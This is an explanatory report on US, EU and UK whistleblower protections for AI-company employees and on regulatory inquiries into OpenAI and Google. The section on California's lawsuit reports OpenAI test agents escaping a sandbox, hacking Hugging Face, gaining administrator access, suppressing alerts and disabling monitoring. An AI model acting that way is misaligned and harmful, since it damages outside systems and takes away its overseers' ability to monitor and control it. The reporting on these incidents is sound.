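The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company has cheated the government out of money. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling from November, describes the procedure. The whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take it over. If the government declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (National Law Review, 2025) puts the whistleblower's share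 at 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government takes the case and 25% to 30% if it does not.

The government keeps the power to end the suit, even after declining to join it. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor running sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She alleged that the trial data were unreliable and that the government had therefore bought the vaccine on false pretences. The government stepped in to have her suit dismissed, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden its agencies. The court upheld the dismissal. An administration that depended on an AI developer's models could make similar arguments to end a suit against that developer, even if the evidence were strong.

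Jackson also lost her claim for retaliation, although Ventavia had dismissed her on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. The Act protects efforts to stop fraud on the government, but only if the employer knows about them. The trial court held that her complaint did not adequately allege either such efforts or Ventavia's knowledge of them, and the appeals court agreed that her claim failed. How an engineer at an AI company words a concern could therefore matter a great deal. "We skipped the safety tests" may describe only a breach of procedure, while "We are billing the Army for safety tests that we skipped" describes a false claim.

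Defendants have also argued that these private suits are unconstitutional. In 2024 a Florida judge held that a whistleblower who sues for the government exercises the power of a federal officer without having been appointed. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. The National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* explained the court's reasoning that a whistleblower's role lasts for only one case. Four other appeals courts also uphold the suits, according to Mondaq's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality*. But the Eleventh Circuit sent two other arguments, about presidential power, back to the lower court to decide, and at least three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about the suits.

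Despite the dispute, whistleblowers filed nearly 1,300 suits in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 980 the year before. If the Supreme Court struck the suits down, employees would lose their share of the money. The protection against retaliation would probably survive, because an employee who sues over her own dismissal isn't acting for the government.

Two other statutes protect the staff of federal contractors, one for defence and NASA contracts and one for most other agencies. An employee can report gross waste or mismanagement of a contract, or a related breach of law. She can also report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The wording doesn't require this danger to be illegal or to concern the contract, though a company might well dispute that reading. She can report to Congress, an agency's inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, or a manager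 whose job includes investigating misconduct. If the company retaliates, she has three years to complain to the inspector general. The agency can order the company to reinstate and compensate her, and if the agency doesn't, she can sue the company.

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which probably brought many of their employees under the defence statute. Separate rules govern work for the intelligence agencies.

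### California's two laws

Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees of companies of any size. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. She can report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. She can also refuse to take part in something illegal.

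Under this section of the law, a whistleblower can sue without first complaining to an agency, and she usually has three years to do so. The burden of proof works as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley. She can recover her losses and legal fees, and a court can add a penalty of up to $10,000. An arbitration agreement may still keep the case out of court. Kim is relying on this section in his suit against xAI.

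SB 53, California's frontier AI act, is narrower. It protects employees from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents and their company has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

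These employees can report, among other things, a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, which Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticised as too high in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. A chatbot that encourages a few vulnerable people to harm themselves would not meet it. The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

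A report about misled investors therefore usually falls under section 1102.5 rather than SB 53. If an accountant tells her manager that the company invented the revenue figures in a funding pitch, she is reporting a suspected violation of federal securities law, and section 1102.5 protects her. SB 53 doesn't, because invented revenue poses no catastrophic risk and she doesn't work on safety.

The exception is a lie to investors about safety. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the act, including its bans on false statements about catastrophic risk and on large developers misstating how well they follow their published safety frameworks. An employee who tests models for biological weapons risks and reports that a prospectus described tests nobody ran could use both laws.

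SB 53 gives more protection than section 1102.5 when nobody has broken the law. A safety researcher who tells the attorney general that a lawful model release could lead to mass deaths may have a claim under SB 53, but she would have none under section 1102.5 because she has no violation to report.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would close much of that gap nationwide. Senator Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties.

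The U.S. Senate text protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. The second is any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that the problem falls into one of these categories. The text protects reports to a federal regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager, but not to the press.

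Sayidali and colleagues illustrated the difference with an OpenAI model that escaped a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her, because she might not have been able to name a law that the company was about to break. Under the bill, she would have needed to show only that she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific and that the company was failing to deal with it.

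The bill would also cover many reports about misled investors. A company that lied to investors about how it tested a model would arguably breach federal law related to AI development. The bill would protect employees who reported the lie even if they did so only internally and worked at a private company, which would close the gap that *Digital Realty* left for OpenAI's staff.

Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue if the department did not decide within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill offers no reward for information, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) noted.

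No contract could waive these rights, including an agreement that requires arbitration before an employee seeks relief. Exit terms like those OpenAI once used would be unenforceable against a protected disclosure.

Under S. 1792, an employee who waited more than 90 days to complain to the Labor Department might lose her claim. She would generally have six years to sue, but she could sue only after complaining to the department. Those complaints would follow the procedures of an aviation safety statute, which gives employees 90 days to file. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedures but sets its own limit of 180 days. S. 1792 sets no limit of its own, so a court might apply the 90-day one.

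Congress has not passed the bill. The Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 groups later sent the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, a letter supporting it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reported that senators from both parties blocked a series of such requests during that session. On 5 November Legal 500 said the bill was still pending.

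The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, either alone or as part of the defence bill. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley will therefore lose control of the Judiciary Committee, but three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, and one of them could introduce it again.

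It is less clear whether this year's broader AI legislation will include similar protections. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June, included whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They then split the draft into separate bills, and its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists that bill's main duties as publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and submitting to outside review, but lists nothing for employees. As introduced, the bill would also have replaced state frontier safety laws such as California's, though Transformer reported in December that a revised version would not override stronger state laws.

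### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. They can report to their employer or directly to the authorities. Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2021.

European law can also protect someone who goes public, including to a journalist, in limited circumstances, for example if officials fail to act on a report in time or if the public faces imminent danger. If her employer then dismisses her, it has to prove it had another reason. No contract can waive these rights, but each country sets its own compensation.

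The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee who reported a breach was protected only if the breach also fell into a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it anonymously, in any EU language, and the office can send them questions through it. For the channel's first eight months, though, an employee whose name came out might have had no protection from dismissal.

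A lie told only to private investors in America may not break any EU law, but national laws are sometimes broader. Ireland, where several of the developers have offices, protects workers who report a crime or a breach of almost any legal obligation, including obligations under another country's law. An Irish worker who loses her job for making a protected disclosure can receive up to five years' pay.

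Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are revealing a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health or safety, and that doing so is in the public interest. They can tell their employer or a designated regulator and, under stricter conditions, the press. Compensation for dismissal over such a disclosure has no upper limit. Britain has no law specific to frontier AI, so an engineer at Google DeepMind in London who feared that a release would be dangerous but legal would probably have to rely on the health and safety ground.

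### An example: the overstated funding document

Suppose a company tells investors in a fundraising document that it completes every test in its published safety framework before it releases a model. An engineer who runs those tests knows that the company released two models before she had finished. She tells her manager that the document is false, and a month later the company dismisses her. Whether the law protects her depends on where she works and whether she had also written to the SEC.

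| Where she works | If she told only her manager | If she had also written to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in San Francisco, before it listed | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 and Dodd-Frank |
| Anthropic in San Francisco, now | Section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley | Section 1102.5, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank |
| OpenAI in San Francisco | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 and Dodd-Frank |
| Either company's office in Dublin | Irish law | Irish law, for the report to her manager |

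The three San Francisco engineers may also have a claim under SB 53, because their job is to assess dangerous models and the false statement concerned the safety framework. A colleague in the finance department who noticed the same false statement would not have a claim under that law.

Anthropic's stock market listing matters most to an engineer there who wants to keep her case out of arbitration. Before the November listing, an arbitration clause in her contract could have sent her claim to a private hearing. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she can now insist on a court, provided she complains to the Labor Department within 180 days. The lie she reports doesn't have to be in a public document. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to six companies alongside its public offering, The Tech Portal reported, and a lie in the papers for such a sale could also be fraud.

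An engineer who spoke up in October and lost her job in December would be in a less certain position. The Act prohibits a listed company from dismissing someone because of a lawful report, which suggests that her protection depends on whether the company was listed when it dismissed her. Anthropic could reply that she had no protection when she made the report.

The OpenAI engineer might try another argument for protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors, and OpenAI supplies listed companies such as Microsoft. But lower courts have usually limited that ruling to reports of fraud connected with the contractor's work for the listed company. The Act would probably not protect an engineer who reported that OpenAI had made a false claim to its own investors.

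If the engineer worked in Dublin, writing to the SEC would add little protection, because American courts have generally refused to apply the retaliation provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank to people who work abroad. She could still receive an SEC reward, and Irish law would protect her for reporting to her manager. If the company had given the same false account of its testing to the AI Office, she could also report that as a possible breach of the AI Act.

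The False Claims Act would not help any of these engineers, because the company deceived investors, not the government. It would help them if the company had made the same claim in a winning bid for a federal contract.

### Arguments against broader protection

AI companies depend on secrets that a competitor or a foreign government would pay heavily for, and wider protection would encourage employees to disclose more of them. S. 1792 limits this risk by protecting only lawful reports made to officials or within the company. It would not protect an engineer who posted a model's code online. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

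That answer is incomplete because the 2016 immunity covers suspected violations of law, while S. 1792 would also encourage reports of dangers that break no law, without expressly extending the immunity to them. The bill also lets employees report to any member of Congress, and not every congressional office can keep a technical secret safe. Congress could fix both problems by extending the immunity and naming an office equipped to receive sensitive reports.

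Another objection is that the bill's terms are too vague for a company to know what it must not punish. Sayidali and colleagues reply that "substantial and specific danger" has been part of federal whistleblower law for decades and that courts have not taken it to mean a catastrophe. But judges have applied the phrase mostly to government workplaces, where people often agree on what the hazards are. Researchers at the same AI company can disagree about whether a model poses any serious danger, so many sincere warnings could count as reasonable.

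The bill's definition of AI is harder to defend because it includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". The bill also applies to nearly every employer, so it would probably cover a bank that uses software to score loan applications. Congress could solve this by limiting the law to large developers, as California did, but then the law would not protect people who see AI fail in hospitals or police departments.

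Business groups also argue that existing laws are enough and that new ones mainly produce lawsuits. According to Vanatko, the US Chamber of Commerce took a similar position in *Digital Realty*, arguing that protecting internal reporters under Dodd-Frank would bring more costly suits and bypass the Labor Department. S. 1792 would address part of this objection by requiring employees to go to the department first.

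Existing law already protects some employees who report lies to investors. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco who reports one to her manager has a good claim under California law if she is fired for it. Employees who report dangers that break no law have much less protection. Sayidali and colleagues say that most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. An engineer at a Texas start-up with no federal contracts could be fired for warning her manager that a legal product is likely to kill someone, and have no whistleblower statute to sue under.

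## Complaints to regulators and official inquiries

An employee who writes to the SEC gains legal protection, but the agency doesn't have to investigate or tell her what it decided. Most of what outsiders know about complaints against AI developers comes from leaks, the people who complained, or officials who announce their own inquiries.

### What the SEC does with a tip

Anyone can send the SEC a tip, even if they never worked for the company. Tips can be anonymous, but an anonymous tipster needs a lawyer to qualify for a reward, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Anyone who wants a reward must also sign a declaration under penalty of perjury, which discourages lying but doesn't rule out honest mistakes.

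The SEC's enforcement staff review every tip. They are more likely to pursue one that names the people involved or points to internal documents, so an engineer who cites particular emails has a better chance than one who describes a dishonest culture. They cannot act on a complaint unrelated to securities law, such as a bare warning that a model is dangerous, though they can pass it to another agency.

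If a tip looks credible, SEC staff may open a "matter under inquiry", a preliminary look at the facts. They need very little evidence to do so, and a newspaper article can prompt one. Under the agency's Enforcement Manual, they should normally close the matter or turn it into a full investigation within 60 days. They weigh how serious the suspected violation is, how much investors may have lost, and whether the conduct is recent enough to penalise.

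SEC staff can ask for documents at any stage, but they need a formal order of investigation to compel anyone to produce them. The order lets named staff members issue subpoenas and question witnesses under oath. It is an early step and doesn't mean the SEC has found a violation. Since March 2025, the agency's commissioners have had to approve each order, according to Davis Polk's *SEC updates its enforcement manual*. Before then, enforcement officials could approve one themselves.

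When staff plan to recommend charges, they usually send the company a Wells notice describing the proposed charges. The company typically has four weeks to reply. The commissioners then decide whether to bring a case, and the public may hear nothing about the investigation unless they do.

Many investigations end without a case. Staff may decide that the evidence is too weak, that the events happened too long ago or that the agency has more important work. The 2026 edition of the manual also tells them to consider whether a private lawsuit would deal with the matter better. Staff then normally send the company a termination letter, which means only that they have finished and have recommended no action so far. According to the manual, the letter does not exonerate anyone.

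The SEC keeps complaints and investigations private to protect its work and the people under scrutiny. Staff should not tell even a member of Congress who forwards a complaint whether the agency is looking into it. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, and ten years to recover the profits of a fraud that requires proof of scienter. If it has said nothing two years after a complaint, staff may have rejected the complaint within a week or may still be questioning witnesses. The SEC has said nothing about the 2024 complaint over OpenAI's exit agreements.

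The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before, when the law firm Phillips & Cohen put the total at about 24,980. Tips from everyone else therefore rose from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000, much more than the increase in the total. Senders classified 11% of the 2025 tips as concerning company disclosures and finances, the category that best fits a claim that an AI developer misled its investors.

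The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 2025 and refused awards to another 275. In 2024, it awarded more than $255 million to 47 people. These figures don't show how likely a tip is to earn an award, because most awards are for tips from earlier years, and the SEC pays only when a case brings penalties above $1 million and it collects the money. One whistleblower in 2025 had identified key witnesses and saved staff a great deal of time, but received nothing because the SEC had collected nothing from the defendant. An award is good evidence that a tip was useful, but the lack of one is very little evidence that a tip was false.

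### A former Google employee's complaint

In August 2025 a former Google employee complained to the SEC that the company had misled investors and regulators about its AI principles. Google had promised in those principles not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, and the complainant says Google included these policies in federal filings. The Washington Post reviewed a copy of the complaint and reported on it in February 2026.

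Reports differ on the date of the complaint because The Post wrote only "in August". The article gives the year for events in 2024 but omits it for events in late 2025, such as the Pentagon's December announcement that it would offer Gemini to its staff. August therefore means August 2025. Google had dropped the promise in February 2025, so the complaint concerns what the company told investors before then.

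The complainant enclosed internal Google documents. They show that in July 2024 someone using an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division for help making Gemini identify objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The person also described a bug that sometimes made Gemini fail. Google's support staff offered suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the customer said the problem had resolved itself.

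The documents do not directly establish who the customer was. The email address is more important evidence than the name on the request, which matches that of a publicly listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company. The complainant alleges that CloudEx works for the IDF. CloudEx had sponsored a 2024 conference called "IT for IDF", which fits that allegation but does not prove it. Neither CloudEx nor the IDF answered The Post's questions. If the name match is a coincidence, the customer may well have been a member of the Israeli military, which would do little to help Google.

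The claim that the footage came from Gaza has less support. The complainant offered no specific evidence for it, as The Jerusalem Post also noted. Nor do the documents appear to show what the customer did with the results. Software that finds soldiers in video can help an army choose targets, protect its own troops or train drone operators, and under the principles, the purpose could matter a great deal.

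Google answered that the account's small monthly bill "makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible". The Post pointed out that Google's cloud video service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute, so $200 would cover nearly 39 hours of video, including the free minutes. The customer was asking about Gemini, which may have been priced differently, but the comparison suggests that a small bill doesn't rule out useful military work.

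Google described the help as standard help-desk information, but its staff also ran internal tests, which is hard to reconcile with that description unless Google counts such tests as ordinary support. Investigators could settle whether the help was standard by comparing the support log with how staff handled similar requests from other customers.

Even if Google broke its principles, the money involved was immaterial, since a customer paying $200 a month brings in $2,400 a year and Alphabet's 2024 revenue was about $350 billion. The complainant has a better argument about the possible effects of disclosure. Google gave up a Pentagon drone contract in 2018 after employees objected, and in April 2024 it fired more than 50 workers, according to a group representing them, after protests against its work for Israel. News that staff were helping the IDF find soldiers in drone footage could have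 provoked more protests and driven away employees or customers, a risk an investor might reasonably want to know about.

But many investors might have been indifferent, or even pleased. Google has since openly sought military business. It is hard to tell from the share price how investors felt, because Google withdrew the promise on the day in February 2025 that Alphabet published its annual results. The shares fell the next day, but investors were also reacting to Alphabet's slower cloud growth and spending plans.

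The complainant would also find it hard to prove what Google's leaders knew. A support worker who helps with a bug doesn't write the company's filings. The complainant alleges that a Google employee copied in on the request worked on the IDF's cloud account. This suggests that the request reached someone who knew who the customer was, but it doesn't show that the people who approved the filings had heard of it. Evidence of a wider practice would be more useful. In January 2025, The Post reported that Google staff had rushed to give the Israeli military more access to AI after the attacks of October 2023. If senior managers approved that work while the company was telling investors that its principles ruled it out, the SEC would have a much stronger case than one support request provides.

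The SEC declined to comment on the complaint. It does not appear to have announced any investigation or finding since.

### The SEC's inquiry into OpenAI

The SEC has also looked into whether OpenAI misled its investors. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and he returned less than two weeks later. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was examining his internal communications. The agency had sent OpenAI a subpoena in December and was seeking records from current and former officials and directors, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*.

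The Wall Street Journal attributed its report of the subpoena to unnamed people familiar with the investigation, and Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) repeated that description. Outsiders therefore have to rely on those people's word that the subpoena existed and about what it covered. If they were right, the inquiry had passed the preliminary stage, since SEC staff need a formal order to issue a subpoena. But some of them described the investigation as a predictable response to the board's statement, and one said that the SEC had not identified any specific statement by Altman as misleading.

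The board's statement, unlike the subpoena, is public, but it concerned Altman's communications with the directors, and lying to a director is different from lying to an investor. The two could be connected. For example, if the directors did not know about one of Altman's business interests, they could not have corrected a document assuring investors that he had no conflicts. Nobody has publicly identified such a document.

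During the investigation, OpenAI was also pitching a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares from existing holders. The sale valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. It would be worth checking what the company told those buyers about Altman's dismissal and the subpoena.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to the report, according to FOX Business' *SEC reportedly investigating OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s communications*. In March 2024 it published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, according to techyes' *Openai sam altman investigation board results*. After the dismissal, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had told staff much the same, blaming a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI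 confidentially files paperwork for IPO*.

WilmerHale's conclusion is stronger evidence than Lightcap's message, because WilmerHale conducted a formal review and Lightcap was not on the board. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check the evidence for the conclusion. Both statements also address only why the directors dismissed Altman, which is a narrower question than the SEC's. The directors could have dismissed him for reasons unrelated to investors, without examining what investors had been told.

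Neither the SEC nor OpenAI appears to have announced how the inquiry ended, or whether it has. The SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone, according to OODA Loop. OpenAI could have published a termination letter if it had received one, but its silence is only weak evidence that it didn't, since it may not want to draw attention to an old story. The SEC has until late 2028 to seek penalties for any false statement made in late 2023.

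OpenAI's draft registration statement is still confidential, but it may reveal more, because companies often tell prospective shareholders about investigations that could affect them. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it wanted to focus on safety, according to ynet's *סם אלטמן*.

### Requests about conflicts of interest in May 2026

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Altman for documents about conflicts of interest at OpenAI. Comer wanted to know whether people who run nonprofits were using the organisations' money to inflate the value of companies they partly own. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation remains part of its structure.

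His concern about Helion, the fusion company, shows how this could work. The $500 million investment that Altman reportedly proposed would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. OpenAI would have received less than 2% of the company. But if investors accepted the new price, every existing stake would have become more than six times as valuable on paper. A 10% stake would have risen from less than $600 million to $3.5 billion.

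That would not necessarily have been improper. Companies often do business with firms their executives have invested in, and they manage the conflict by leaving the decision to people without a stake. Helion might also have been worth $35 billion to a company that needs enormous amounts of electricity. The important questions are whether Altman told the board about his interest and stayed out of the decision.

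Comer asked for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, all documents about the audit committee that reviews its directors' and officers' conflicts, and a briefing from a senior OpenAI lawyer. The committee's documents are much more useful for testing the allegation than the policies, which would show only what the rules were, because they could show whether the committee reviewed the Helion proposal and what Altman told it.

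The Wall Street Journal, the committee's source for the Helion proposal, also reported that the plan had "unnerved" some OpenAI employees, who avoided an internal chat channel about it because they feared their messages might end up in court. If so, investigators may have fewer records from the time and may have to rely on employees' memories of what they thought. Comer had a firmer source for his claim that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund, because that information had emerged in court earlier the same week.

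Comer set a deadline of 22 May, but OpenAI could refuse because he sent a request rather than a subpoena. Neither side appears to have published what the company provided. Democrats will control the House from January, so Comer will lose the chairmanship and his successor will decide whether to continue.

Four days after Comer's letter, ten state attorneys general led by Austin Knudsen of Montana wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. They asked the agency to examine OpenAI's filings closely when the company goes public, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They argued that state pension funds could become "forced buyers" of the shares. Many pension funds own index funds, which must buy a company's shares once it joins the index, so the pension funds could end up owning OpenAI even if their managers disliked its governance.

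The attorneys general wanted OpenAI's filings to disclose conflicts of interest and executives' transactions, and warned that leaving these out could lead to an investigation. They did not accuse the company of having already misled investors. Like Comer, they were responding to reports about Altman's investments. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. SpaceX's filings had also drawn attention about a week earlier, when SOC Investment Group asked the SEC to scrutinise them because it doubted the company's financial figures.

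The attorneys general may get a fuller public answer than the former Google employee. When SEC staff review a registration statement, they send the company written questions. The agency publishes those letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. If OpenAI lists, anyone will be able to see whether the SEC asked about Altman's investments and how the company replied. Investors deciding whether to buy at the offering will have the registration statement but not that correspondence.

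### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has investigated OpenAI much more publicly. He announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served an investigative subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

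The case arose from an attack in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. AI agents running on the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI itself announced the incident on 21 July and called it a "warning shot". The two sides therefore agree that the attack happened, but Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how well it controlled its tests.

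In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but had broken its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. If OpenAI's staff missed the signs, they may have sincerely believed that their monitoring worked. But if they saw the signs and the company kept assuring people that the tests were under control, it knew its assurances were false.

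Bonta's main complaint about how OpenAI treated his own office is that it withheld information. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. A company may have lawful reasons to resist a broad subpoena, and refusing to answer an official is not the same as lying to one. A judge could compare what Bonta requested with what OpenAI sent.

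Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company has little reason to invent such failures, so these admissions are strong evidence that the events happened.

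The admissions are weaker evidence that OpenAI misled anyone. The company made them after July, and what it learned afterwards does not show what it knew when it gave its earlier assurances. To show that it did mislead someone, Bonta needs the exact words and dates of the assurances, and logs or messages showing what staff knew at the time. He has so far made his allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that he believes they are true but does not claim direct knowledge.

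CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK pointed out that these were losses of control that OpenAI had reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some were clearly serious. Bonta alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI and reached non-public data on Australian government websites. Others may have been minor, but outsiders cannot tell how many without a list.

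Former employees play only a small part in the published case. In the complaint's introduction, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Their warning was an opinion about where AI development might lead, not an account of OpenAI's test environment or its promises to the public. Neither the introduction nor the Associated Press report attributes any fact about the July tests to a former employee.

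Bonta's department has invited anyone with information about such incidents to come forward. In August, 15 attorneys general led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its documents and not to punish employees who report wrongdoing. As the lawsuit proceeds, the state can question current and former staff under oath. Someone who worked on the sandbox in June could say whether anyone noticed the warning signs, and investigators could check that account against the logs.

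Bonta has an easier legal task than an investor suing for securities fraud. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by showing that a business practice was likely to deceive the public, without proving that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money by relying on what it said. Much will still depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's statements. A promise to "take safety seriously" would probably be puffery, whereas a statement that staff watched every test could be false.

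He has also sued for public nuisance, arguing that OpenAI's testing endangers a large part of the public. Unsafe testing can be a nuisance even if every assurance the company gave was honest, so a victory for California would not show that OpenAI had misled the public unless the court found that in deciding the other claim.

The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, the return of money or profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation of the competition law. The total could depend mostly on how the court counts violations. Twenty misleading statements, counted once each, would cost each defendant $50,000. If the court counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading statement, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

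OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the case.

Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry. Bonta himself joined a letter to Congress in September that cited serious cyber incidents at several leading labs. But that argument could hurt OpenAI, because if developers widely knew that agents could escape, it is harder to call the July attack unforeseeable. Because the improvements Pusateri listed came after the attack, they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading, though they may persuade a judge that the company needs fewer new restrictions.

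## Press investigations based on former employees

Reporters cannot issue subpoenas or question people under oath, but they publish what they learn, while the SEC usually keeps complaints secret. Employees who talk to reporters rarely have legal protection, so many speak only if the publication withholds their names. Readers then have to judge claims from people they cannot identify.

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI and Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that they worked on it for about eighteen months and interviewed more than a hundred people. Much of the article is about whether Altman was honest with colleagues, directors and business partners. It also includes allegations about how OpenAI planned to deal with governments and what Altman told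 them.

### The plan to set governments bidding

In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, suggested that an international body could help countries cooperate on AI safety and avoid an arms race. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, allegedly proposed that the company instead enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. Staff came to call this the "countries plan". Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* reports that Hedley told The New Yorker the reasoning seemed to be that the approach had worked for nuclear weapons. Hedley was appalled that colleagues would consider selling such a dangerous technology to Vladimir Putin.

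Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan a little differently. In his version every country would have to pay, not just the winner of a bidding war, because a country that refused would be in danger if its rivals were paying. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two people each protect themselves by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. The two versions may come from different meetings, or Brockman may never have settled the details. Unsettled details would fit OpenAI's claim that staff were only exploring ideas, but they would also fit a serious plan at an early stage.

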